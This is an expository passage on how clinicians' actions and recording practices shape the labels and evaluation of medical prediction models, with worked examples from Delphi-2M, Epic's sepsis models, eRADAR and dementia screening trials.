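The link described earlier between hospital records and Delphi-2M's predictions partly reflects how UK Biobank compiles diagnoses. They come from general practices, hospitals, death certificates and the participants themselves, and many participants lack one or more of these sources. The model isn't given a person's sources, but it can infer them from the diagnosis codes because each source contributes characteristic diseases. For example, 93% of septicaemia (blood poisoning) diagnoses come from hospitals, and the model predicted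 a septicaemia rate eight times higher for people who had any other hospital record. More generally, Shmatko and colleagues found that diseases from the same source influenced one another's predicted rates more than diseases from different sources did.

Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, found a similar trace in a model they based loosely on Delphi-2M and trained on 5.1 million first diagnoses from UK Biobank. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at any time. One component responded almost exclusively to diagnoses that participants had reported themselves, although the model never received the source of a diagnosis as an input. The model could identify these diagnoses by date, because many are dated 1 July, apparently a placeholder for an unknown day. The component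 switched off when the researchers changed the date of such a diagnosis to 15 June, and it switched on in 90.6% of cases when they moved other diagnoses to 1 July. Delphi-2M could not have learned this in the same way, since it uses ages rather than calendar dates. The experiment did not measure how far the placeholder altered the model's predictions of disease.

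## Sepsis: alerts trained on the moment clinicians respond

Researchers could check the diabetes models against a blood test that every participant had taken, but sepsis has no such test. It occurs when the body injures its own tissues and organs in response to an infection, and doctors have to infer it from signs such as confusion, fast breathing, low blood pressure and abnormal blood results, all of which can have other causes. The best outside check on a sepsis model is therefore when clinicians started to act, which hospital records show almost to the minute.

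Sepsis accounts for about a third of deaths in American hospitals, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). In the same article, Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor, says the symptoms are vague and hospitals still miss many cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite studies that link each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. An alert a few hours before anyone suspected sepsis could therefore save lives.

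*Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025), a study of 34,087 patients, found that giving antibiotics within the recommended deadlines may not improve short-term mortality for many people with suspected sepsis. About 40% of the patients had only possible sepsis, and very few of those developed it, so an alert that speeds up their antibiotics does them little good.

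### How a patient gets the label

Most researchers use a definition called Sepsis-3. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, describe sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction that results from a faulty response to infection. They did not try to define infection itself. For a companion study, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, had to find infected patients in 1.3 million hospital records, so they needed rules that a computer could apply. The usual version has three steps:

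1. *Find a suspected infection.* The record must show both antibiotics and a culture, which is a sample of blood, urine or another body fluid that a laboratory checks for microbes. If the culture came first, the antibiotics must follow within 72 hours. If the antibiotics came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours.
2. *Date the infection.* It begins at whichever of the two events came first.
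3. *Look for organ dysfunction.* Between 48 hours before that time and 24 hours after it, the patient's SOFA score must rise by at least 2 points. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. Among hospital patients with a suspected infection, a score of 2 or more goes with a risk of death of roughly 10%.

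"Suspected infection" thus means that a clinician suspected one and acted on it. No laboratory has to find any microbes. In the Pennsylvania hospitals that Seymour and colleagues studied, 148,907 hospital visits met the rule, and about 5% of these had confirmed bacteria in the blood. (Many real infections never reach the blood, so the other 95% were not necessarily mistakes.)

Suppose a man arrives at noon, confused and with a creatinine of 2.2 mg/dL, which scores 2 SOFA points. At 6 pm a doctor suspects a urinary infection, sends a culture and starts antibiotics, and the man is labeled as having sepsis. If the doctor instead blames dehydration and orders neither, the man is never labeled, even if he has an infection and dies of it. A model trained on his record then learns that patients like him do not have sepsis. The recording propensity of sepsis, to use the term for diagnosis codes,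 is the probability that clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics for a person who has it.

The organ score also depends on clinicians, though less completely. Calculating it in full requires blood tests that somebody has to order, and some of its points come from treatments, such as drugs that raise blood pressure. It also needs a starting value, which Singer and colleagues allow researchers to assume is zero for anyone without known organ problems. A patient with unrecorded advanced kidney disease could therefore seem to have kidneys that had suddenly begun to fail.

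These rules leave open which moment counts as the onset of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used the time a patient first met the criteria. Dutta and colleagues used the time of the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first, so their study defines onset by a clinician's action.

### Label leakage in the first Epic model

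Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression whose inputs included antibiotics. It gave every inpatient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 20 minutes.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, based on a combination of two official American definitions rather than Sepsis-3. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The table gives the sensitivity and positive predictive value for a score of 6 or more, the hospital's alert threshold.

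| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figures in the top row have no practical use because they include scores from after the patient developed sepsis. The middle row includes only scores from before the official onset, which is common practice. For the bottom row, Kamran and colleagues stopped at the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. Before any of those orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

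The earlier cut-off matters because clinicians usually acted before the official onset. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, they placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. Among patients who received antibiotics, the median order came 55 minutes before that point, and a quarter came more than 11 hours before it.

Kamran and colleagues attribute part of the model's apparent accuracy to label leakage, the use of inputs that exist only because a clinician already suspected the condition. Say a doctor orders antibiotics at 3 pm and the patient meets the sepsis criteria at 4 pm. The order raises the model's next score, at 3.20 pm at the latest. An evaluation that stops at the official onset counts this as at least 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor learns nothing from the alert. Training encourages leakage because few inputs predict a sepsis label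 as well as treatment for sepsis does.

Kamran and colleagues tested whether the model did worse before treatment only because any model has less data to work with early in a hospital stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers divided patients into fifths by number of orders. In every fifth, the model did worse before treatment than before patients met the criteria, although the gap was smaller for patients with more data.

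They also built a simple comparison model that left out clinicians' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits. When they moved the cut-off back to the first sign of treatment, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's drop of 0.09 reflects the shortage of early data, the same shortage explains more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15, which leaves about 0.06 for leakage. This estimate is rough, partly because nursing scores may reflect a nurse's suspicions, but it suggests that the Epic model's main problem before treatment was that it had little ability to detect sepsis.

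The scoring method may explain why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5. The typical patient with sepsis met the criteria 5 hours after admission, which leaves time for about 15 scores, and fewer before the first order. The typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours, and one who had none of the four orders could receive more than 250 scores. The highest of 250 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 15 even if the scores are random.

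### Patients whom nobody tests

The absence of a test order can also mislead a model. In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) studied patients at a Boston emergency department, most of whom had at least mildly abnormal vital signs. In the training set, 51% of patients without sepsis never had a lactate test, compared with 1% of patients with sepsis. A model that used only whether a patient had the test, not the result, would have an AUROC of about 0.75.

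Some developers have used this. Prasad and colleagues quote the description of one sepsis model whose developers replaced every missing value with −9,999 because they found that this improved performance. High lactate values are the dangerous ones, so this gives patients whose lactate was not tested an impossibly reassuring result.

A model that relies on clinicians' test orders can look accurate when evaluated on old records, but it could do harm on a ward. If nobody suspects sepsis, nobody orders the lactate test, the model gives a low score, and the doctor takes that as a reason not to order the test. Prasad and colleagues call this an awareness deadlock. They present it as a theoretical risk and did not measure how often it happens.

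Their solution was to use only information that a hospital has for nearly every patient on arrival. A model based on age, sex and the first set of vital signs had an AUROC of 0.77 in patients it had not seen in training. Adding an indicator for serious chronic illness and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone had reported fatigue or confusion, raised it to 0.83. These figures are not comparable with the Michigan ones because the researchers added patients who were likely to have sepsis. Their outcome required a blood culture and several days of antibiotics, so the label still depended on clinicians' suspicion even though the inputs no longer did.

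### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting instead of logistic regression and is trained on Sepsis-3 labels, and each health system can retrain it on data from its own patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They used both the usual cut-off, when a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and an alternative, when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For the other measures, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before the patient met the criteria.

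| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before the first order, in flagged cases | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began too early to score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

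The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues removed everything after clinicians' first order, so the new version does not depend on clinicians' reactions the way the old one seemed to. The old version also did worse on the same visits, both before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, when its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, and before the first order, so the improvement is not only a result of testing on different patients.

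At these positive predictive values, about one in every four to eight flagged patients goes on to meet the criteria. The model gave no reliable score in the first hour to patients without a blood count, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria during that hour, including nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis cases. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's setting.

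The label creates a more basic limit. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study could count only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. A high AUROC before the first order means that the model can identify, often hours ahead, patients whom clinicians will later treat for sepsis. It does not show whether the model would find the patients clinicians miss, although finding them is the main reason for a hospital to want such a model.

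The alerts may also have influenced the labels. All four systems were showing the model's alerts to staff during the study, and an alert can lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, two of the things used to define a Sepsis-3 case. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, but they add that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. That makes a sudden change less likely, and earlier alerts may have affected the records the hospitals used to retrain the new version.

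Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version silently, with no scores visible to clinicians, at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They trained it on the group's own records and tested it on 198,494 later visits. To see how much the result depended on the definition of sepsis, they compared the same scores with three sets of labels:

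| Definition | Main use | What sets the time of onset | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | Signs of inflammation plus organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | National surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

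These hospitals had about two and a half times as many sepsis cases under one official definition as under another. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 but ranked patients best when evaluated against SEP-1, perhaps because SEP-1 defines onset by changes in vital signs and laboratory results, which the model receives as inputs.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' check by removing all scores after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC did not change for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event. This is limited evidence against leakage, at least for Sepsis-3, because onset was already defined by the culture or the antibiotics, so there were few scores left to remove. SEP-1 provides a better test because its onset does not depend on those orders. Under SEP-1, the AUROC fell slightly, which agrees with Wong and colleagues' finding that leakage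 in the second version is small.

When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, but the positive predictive value averaged over all thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That rise is hard to explain if the model only lost useful information. The restriction may also have changed the mix of patients, for example by keeping mostly people sick enough to have a lactate test. Sepsis is more common in such a group but harder to pick out.

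The mix of patients affects the headline figures too. About 68% of the visits in this study were to the emergency department and ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily give a low sepsis score to a patient with a minor injury such as a sprained ankle. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. The Michigan test of the first version included only inpatients, so the gap between its 0.62 and the 0.89 here overstates the difference between the models.

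### Per patient or per prediction

The second version produces a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers can evaluate it per patient or per prediction. Most of the figures above are per patient. They use each patient's highest score before the cut-off to measure whether the model ever identified the right people. A per-prediction figure treats each score as a separate forecast and measures whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours. The per-patient figure suits a decision that a hospital makes once, such as adding someone to a watch list, while the per-prediction figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether the current alert deserves attention.

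Per-patient and per-prediction results can differ greatly. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version both ways at three hospitals near Boston, where it ran silently. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospital visits. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. At the alert threshold that Epic suggested for a first evaluation, there were 6 false alerts for every true one when counted per patient and 24 when counted per prediction.

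Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, the method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which left out false alarms earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole visit, but most of those visits were short (the median was 4.7 hours), so the model had few chances to raise a false alarm. In the Michigan study, where patients without sepsis stayed for days, the length of stay would have made the model look worse. The eight-hour window also relies on hindsight, because no one on a ward knows when a patient's sepsis will begin.

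The low per-prediction figure that Tuttle and colleagues found is not typical of the second version. Wong and colleagues found a per-prediction AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for Sepsis-3 within eight. Both groups had retrained the model on local patients, whereas Tuttle and colleagues used the version that Epic supplies to everyone. Tuttle and colleagues also began two hours after admission, calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results. With this method, a model can't improve its AUROC just by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

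Even the retrained models raise too many false alerts. At the thresholds Wong and colleagues used, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after one goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts that would have come closer to onset.

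### Is the official onset too late?

All of these evaluations use the official onset as the event that a model should predict. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) asked whether clinicians would wait until then to start treatment. They wrote short case descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians would have started 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

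If that is right, a model that predicted the official onset perfectly and recommended treatment at that moment would recommend it seven hours late. Developers often try to give clinicians some warning before onset. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026), for example, uses a public dataset from a 2019 competition in which the label turns positive six hours before the estimated onset. Even an alert at that point would come about an hour later than the average answer in the survey.

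Two things could explain the seven hours. The patients' organs may have begun to fail long after the infection was treatable, in which case Sepsis-3 marks a later stage of illness than the one at which doctors want to act. Or the doctors who treated these patients may have been slower to suspect an infection than the clinicians who reviewed their cases, so the label includes that delay. Either would make the label a poor guide to when treatment should start, but a stricter definition of organ failure would not correct for slow suspicion, and suspecting infection sooner would not change when organs fail.

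Vignettes probably exaggerate how early clinicians would act. The writer chooses which details to include knowing that the patient had sepsis, and the reader gets them in a few paragraphs instead of having to pick them out during a busy shift. Asking when to start antibiotics also hints that the patient needs them. In Kamran and colleagues' data, real antibiotic orders came a median of 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. That median is not strictly comparable with the mean from the vignettes, which also used a different definition of sepsis, but the gap is large enough to suggest that doctors act later on a ward than in vignettes.

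The survey's eight cases were all true sepsis, with no patients who looked septic but turned out to have something else. A clinician who gives antibiotics to everyone with a fever would therefore seem quick to respond, and the unnecessary prescriptions would not appear. A developer who moved the label seven hours earlier based on this survey would not know how many more false alarms to expect. The survey also could not include patients whose infection nobody suspected, because they have no Sepsis-3 onset from which to count back.

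## Dementia: research examinations compared with medical records

Dementia is a decline in memory and thinking severe enough to interfere with daily life. Several diseases cause it, most often Alzheimer's. Like sepsis, it has no single definitive test. But it develops over years rather than hours, so researchers can examine the same people at regular intervals, whether or not anyone is worried about them. A long-running study in Washington State does this, and its examinations later supplied the label for a prediction tool called eRADAR. Researchers have since evaluated eRADAR, and partly rebuilt it, using recorded diagnoses.

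### Why about half of cases have no diagnosis

About 7 million American adults have dementia and only half of them have a diagnosis, according to Barnes, Benjamin and Boscardin (2026) in *Development and validation of machine learning models to predict risk of undiagnosed dementia*. Doctors often blame a lack of time and more urgent problems during visits. Many patients get a diagnosis only after a crisis reveals their symptoms. Few doctors look for the disease, because the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, has found too little evidence to recommend for or against testing everyone. Some patients would also rather not know. Dublin, Greenwood-Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *The electronic health record Risk of Alzheimer's and Dementia Assessment Rule (eRADAR)*, cite an earlier trial in which only about a third of the patients who screened positive accepted further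 tests.

Contact with doctors affects when cognitive decline is diagnosed. Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over, pays for a yearly wellness visit that must include a check for cognitive problems. People who had this visit were more likely to have mild cognitive impairment identified sooner, according to the Sealy Center on Aging's *Annual wellness visits, cognitive function, and early dementia diagnosis* (2026). Mild cognitive impairment is a noticeable decline that does not yet stop a person from living independently. The visit may not be the only reason for the earlier diagnosis, because people who go to check-ups may also be quicker to mention a failing memory.

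Even when a doctor has noticed the problem, the diagnosis codes may not show it. *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* (2025) reports that a review of the full records of 525 older patients found dementia or mild cognitive impairment in 45, of whom only 60% had a relevant code or a prescription for a dementia drug. Asking patients would also miss cases. In *Dementia diagnosis underreporting is common and associated with reduced care engagement*, Minhas (2026) describes a study in which people with probable dementia and a diagnosis in their insurance claims failed to report the dementia much more often than people fail to report other chronic conditions.

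Jones, Dolatshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Incident Dementia Cases Not Recorded in Passive Surveillance Data in Ontario*, estimated the number of missing cases without examining anyone. Their method, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between lists to infer how many cases are on none of them. For example, a hospital list and a prescription list might each contain 100 people with dementia, with 50 people on both. Half of the hospital's patients are on the prescription list, so that list seems to contain half of all cases, which makes 200 in total. The two lists together contain 150 people, so about 50 are missing from both.

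Jones and colleagues applied a more elaborate version, which allows for lists that tend to contain the same people, to the billing, hospital and prescription records of 2 million older adults. The records contained 273,139 new cases over ten years, but the model estimated that there were 472,271, so about 42% had gone unrecorded. The unrecorded share was similar for men and women, for rural and urban areas, and for richer and poorer neighbourhoods. Over three years it was 55%, as would be expected if many of the missing diagnoses were recorded later. The method cannot count people who have no chance of appearing on any list, such as those who never see a doctor, so the true share may be higher.

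### Examining everybody every two years

The Washington study, Adult Changes in Thought, follows older members of Kaiser Permanente Washington, an organisation that insures and treats its members. Researchers assess each participant for dementia every two years and can link the results to the participant's ordinary medical records.

*Development and Validation of eRADAR* (Barnes, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used 16,665 of these visits, by 4,330 people. The examinations found new dementia at 1,015 visits. In 498 of those cases (49%), the Kaiser records had no code for dementia or memory loss and no prescription for a dementia drug. A code for memory loss alone counted as recognition, so the share without a recorded dementia diagnosis was at least 49%.

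The examinations are two years apart, so most of the dementia they found had probably begun since the participant's previous visit. The 49% therefore measures recognition early in the disease, while the "half" in national estimates includes people who have had dementia for many years.

The eRADAR label was positive when an examination found dementia that the medical records did not show. Barnes, Zhou and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. The model's 31 inputs came from the previous two years of records. Some are known risk factors for dementia, such as diabetes and disease of the blood vessels in the brain. Others, including antidepressant prescriptions, a diagnosis of psychosis, weight loss and an abnormal gait, may reflect early signs of dementia that a doctor has treated as something else. Others measure health care use, such as emergency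 department visits.

In the test data, the model's AUROC was 0.81, and about one in six people with scores in the top 5% had unrecognised dementia. One of the model's inputs, a referral for cognitive testing, is a form of label leakage, but only 2.3% of visits had such a referral on record, so it probably contributes little to the AUROC.

Research examinations are expensive, and even this large study yielded only about 350 positive examples for fitting the 31 weights. About 90% of the participants were white, and all were research volunteers. A developer who wants a larger and more varied sample has to use recorded diagnoses.

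### Scoring the tool against recorded diagnoses

Coley, Smith and colleagues (2023) did so in *External Validation of the eRADAR Risk Score for Detecting Undiagnosed Dementia*, but only to test the tool, without changing its weights. They calculated scores each January for 129,315 Kaiser members and for 13,444 patients of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They left out anyone with a recent code for dementia, memory loss or mild cognitive impairment, and counted a first dementia diagnosis within 12 months as a sign that the person already had dementia in January. The table compares their results with those from the research examinations. The last two rows show the results when the tool flags people with the top 10% of scores.

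| | Research examinations | Kaiser records | UCSF records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity | 36% | 54% | 44% |
| Positive predictive value | 11.5% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

The first two columns come from the same health system. The tool finds about a third of unrecognised cases when judged against the research examinations, but seems to find more than half when judged against the medical records.

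The difference may arise because people who get a diagnosis within a year are easier to find. Their dementia is often advanced enough to have caused emergency visits and new prescriptions, which are also the model's inputs. The examinations also caught milder cases that had left few such records. Age may also contribute to the difference. Kaiser members in general were younger than the research participants (73.5 against 79.9 on average), and their ages varied slightly more. Any model that uses age will rank people more easily in a group that includes many people in their sixties, few of whom have dementia. Coley and colleagues' results cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

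The positive predictive value, by contrast, fell, partly because only 1.1% of Kaiser members got a diagnosis in a given year, while 3.1% of the research visits found unrecognised dementia. Coley and colleagues add that missing diagnoses probably make the value look too low.

The same problem affects comparisons between ethnic groups. Coley and colleagues found broadly similar performance across groups, although the numbers at UCSF were small. When the team planned a trial there, it paid more attention to the lower sensitivity in Black patients. With the top 15% flagged, sensitivity at UCSF was 32% in Black patients, compared with 51% in white, 59% in Asian and 72% in Hispanic patients, Dublin and colleagues report. These figures are shares of the people whom doctors later diagnosed. American doctors miss dementia more often in Black and Hispanic patients, so even equal figures would not show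 that the tool finds the same share of people with dementia in each group.

### Refitting the tool on Medicare records

Barnes, Benjamin and Boscardin used recorded diagnoses to choose the weights as well. They built ten overlapping cohorts from insurance claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to Medicare, for a 5% sample of beneficiaries between 2010 and 2021. Each cohort had two years of inputs and a third year in which the researchers looked for a first dementia diagnosis. They assumed that anyone who got one had undiagnosed dementia on 1 January of that year.

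The study covers 8.4 million beneficiaries in cohorts of roughly 840,000, but the same person could appear in several cohorts. The researchers fitted each new version of the model on one cohort and tested it on the next, to avoid testing it on the data used to fit it.

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original eRADAR weights | 0.770 |
| Same inputs, new weights | 0.795 |
| New weights and new inputs | 0.801 |

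For the last version, they used LASSO, a type of regression that drops inputs which add little to the prediction. They estimated that testing the 15% of people with the highest scores could find 54% of those with undiagnosed dementia.

That 54% is a share of the people who were diagnosed during the year. The assumption about 1 January is reasonable for them, since dementia is rarely diagnosed within a few months of appearing. But the figure leaves out everyone else who had dementia on that date. *Passive digital markers (PDMs) for Early Detection of ADRD* (Boustani, Prince and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual wait for a diagnosis at two to five years after symptoms begin. If waits follow the same exponential pattern as in the earlier two-group example, between 61% and 82% of people with undiagnosed dementia would still have no diagnosis a year later. The Medicare label counts all of them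 as healthy, along with people who are never diagnosed. The cohorts also exclude anyone who died during the third year, although a clinic cannot know in January who will survive until December.

The improvement from 0.770 to 0.795 has at least two possible explanations. The benign one is that the inputs had changed. The original tool identified obesity from measured height and weight, and 22% of the research sample qualified. In the Medicare data, where obesity was identified from diagnosis codes, only 5% did. An obesity code evidently means something different from obesity found by measurement, so the model needs to weight it differently. Barnes, Benjamin and Boscardin favour a similar explanation, that patients differ between populations.

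The other explanation is that the label had changed. The original weights came from dementia that doctors had missed, and the new ones came from dementia that doctors were about to diagnose. Refitting would raise the AUROC for recorded diagnoses even if it made the tool worse at finding missed cases, as happened with the anaemia models in UK Biobank. Both explanations could be partly right, and an evaluation against recorded diagnoses cannot separate them. Researchers would have to examine patients whom only one set of weights flags.

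Only two of the new inputs, mild cognitive impairment and Parkinson's disease, were selected in every version that kept the original inputs. A doctor who has recorded mild cognitive impairment is already watching the patient's memory and is more likely to diagnose dementia soon. The code therefore predicts the label well, but the doctor learns little from a flag. The original study and Coley and colleagues' test both excluded patients with this code. Barnes, Benjamin and Boscardin accept that such patients may not be unrecognised, but reply that a flag could still remind a doctor to follow up. That is a fair use of the tool, but it differs from finding people whom nobody suspects of having dementia.

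The Medicare data have the important advantage of containing far more positive examples. About 13% of the people in the highest-scoring tenth received a diagnosis, which is more than 100,000 people, compared with 498 positive examples in the research study. The Medicare data also come from a national sample, though the AUROC was slightly lower for Black and Hispanic beneficiaries than for white ones. Barnes and Benjamin co-founded a company whose parent sells proprietary versions of these algorithms. Boscardin, who has no such tie, supervised the analyses.

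### An algorithm that predicted diagnoses but did not add any

A randomised trial can test whether a tool leads to diagnoses that would not have happened otherwise. *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial at nine clinics that serve poor neighbourhoods of Indianapolis. The trial tested the Passive Digital Marker, a machine-learning algorithm that, like eRADAR, estimates dementia risk from existing records.

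The researchers randomly assigned three clinics to usual care, three to the algorithm alone, and three to the algorithm plus the Quick Dementia Rating System, a ten-question online questionnaire that patients complete in under three minutes. The 5,325 patients were 65 or older and had no recorded dementia or mild cognitive impairment. If either tool gave a positive result, the patient's doctor received a message recommending referral to a memory clinic. The main outcome was a new code for dementia or mild cognitive impairment within 12 months.

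| | Usual care | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| Had tests used to assess dementia | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| New recorded diagnosis | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Odds ratio for a diagnosis (95% interval) | – | 0.84 (0.63 to 1.11) | 1.31 (1.05 to 1.64) |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference from usual care. The interval for the algorithm alone makes a large benefit unlikely, at least in these clinics. An analysis of time to diagnosis found a slight difference in the opposite direction, but it was also consistent with no effect.

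The algorithm could predict, to some extent, whom doctors would diagnose. Patients with a positive result were more likely to get a diagnosis whichever group their clinic was in, even under usual care, where doctors never saw the result. But telling doctors the result did not lead to more diagnoses. An evaluation against past records would have detected the algorithm's predictive ability but not its failure to increase diagnoses.

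The questionnaire answers can account directly for only a small part of the increase in the third group, because only 476 patients there (20.7%) completed it. The figures that Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues report imply that 65 of those 476 (13.7%) got a diagnosis, compared with 290 (15.9%) of the 1,825 who did not complete it. People who struggle with an online form may be more likely to have dementia, which could explain the higher rate among those who did not complete it.

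Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors trust the algorithm more. Because only nine clinics were randomised, the clinics in that group may also have differed from the others by chance, although the researchers estimate that differences between clinics explained less than 1% of the variation in diagnoses. No clinic used the questionnaire alone, so the trial cannot show whether the algorithm contributed anything.

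The trial also doesn't show whether a better label would have changed the result, because no clinic received an algorithm trained on a different label. Its published report does not say what label the algorithm learned from, but it cites a 2020 paper by Ben Miled and others about predicting dementia from routine medical records, so the label was probably recorded diagnoses. For a newer version, Boustani, Prince and colleagues used the agreed results of full cognitive assessments of 204 patients.

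A better label might not have led to more diagnoses. Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues cite an earlier Indiana trial in which research staff gave patients a short cognitive test, which measures cognition much more directly than any algorithm. The test made almost no difference to recorded diagnoses (3.4% with the test, 3.1% without). In a trial in the Bronx, where the patients already had concerns about their memory, a short test more than tripled the odds that doctors would follow up with a diagnosis, tests, treatment or a referral. People seem much more likely to act on a result if the patient or doctor was already worried.

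### The eRADAR trial

The eRADAR team tried to avoid this problem by offering patients an assessment directly. Dublin and colleagues planned the trial at Kaiser and UCSF, using the model's original weights. They randomised doctors rather than clinics and flagged patients in the top 15% of scores. For Black patients at UCSF, they used the top 20% to make up for the model's lower sensitivity in that group.

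If a flagged patient's doctor was in the intervention group, staff invited the patient to a "brain health" visit of 30 to 60 minutes. The visit included questions about everyday tasks, such as managing money and medicines, and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test of memory and thinking. A score below 18 counted as possible dementia. So did a score of 18 to 25 if problems with memory or thinking interfered with at least one of the everyday tasks. The patient's doctor then decided whether to make a diagnosis.

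Barnes, Karliner and colleagues (2025) report the first results in *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High-Risk Patients in Primary Care*. The tool flagged 3,417 patients at Kaiser and 1,271 at UCSF. Of those invited, 29% at Kaiser and 31% at UCSF completed a visit. About half of those who came had signs of impairment. Among them were the 17% of visitors at Kaiser and 21% at UCSF who had possible dementia, and almost a third of visitors at each site who had possible mild cognitive impairment.

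These figures give three estimates of how often a person in the top 15% has unrecognised dementia:

| Evidence of dementia | Kaiser | UCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnosis within a year | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Research examination | 10.0% | – |
| Possible dementia at a trial visit | 17% | 21% |

The recorded diagnoses give by far the lowest estimates, as Coley and colleagues predicted, but the trial figures are probably too high. People who accepted the invitation may already have been worried about their memory, the trial did not exclude people with known mild cognitive impairment, and a short test will wrongly suggest dementia in some people. Patients whom the tool scored low were not invited, so the trial cannot show how many cases the tool missed or how much better using it was than inviting older patients at random.

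Attendance was well below the 50% to 75% that Dublin and colleagues had assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed. But a larger share of those who came had possible dementia than expected. The plan allowed for 5 cases per 100 invitations, based on half of the patients attending and 10% of attendees having dementia. There were actually between 5 and 7 possible cases per 100 invitations, so the trial may still detect an effect if doctors confirm most of them.

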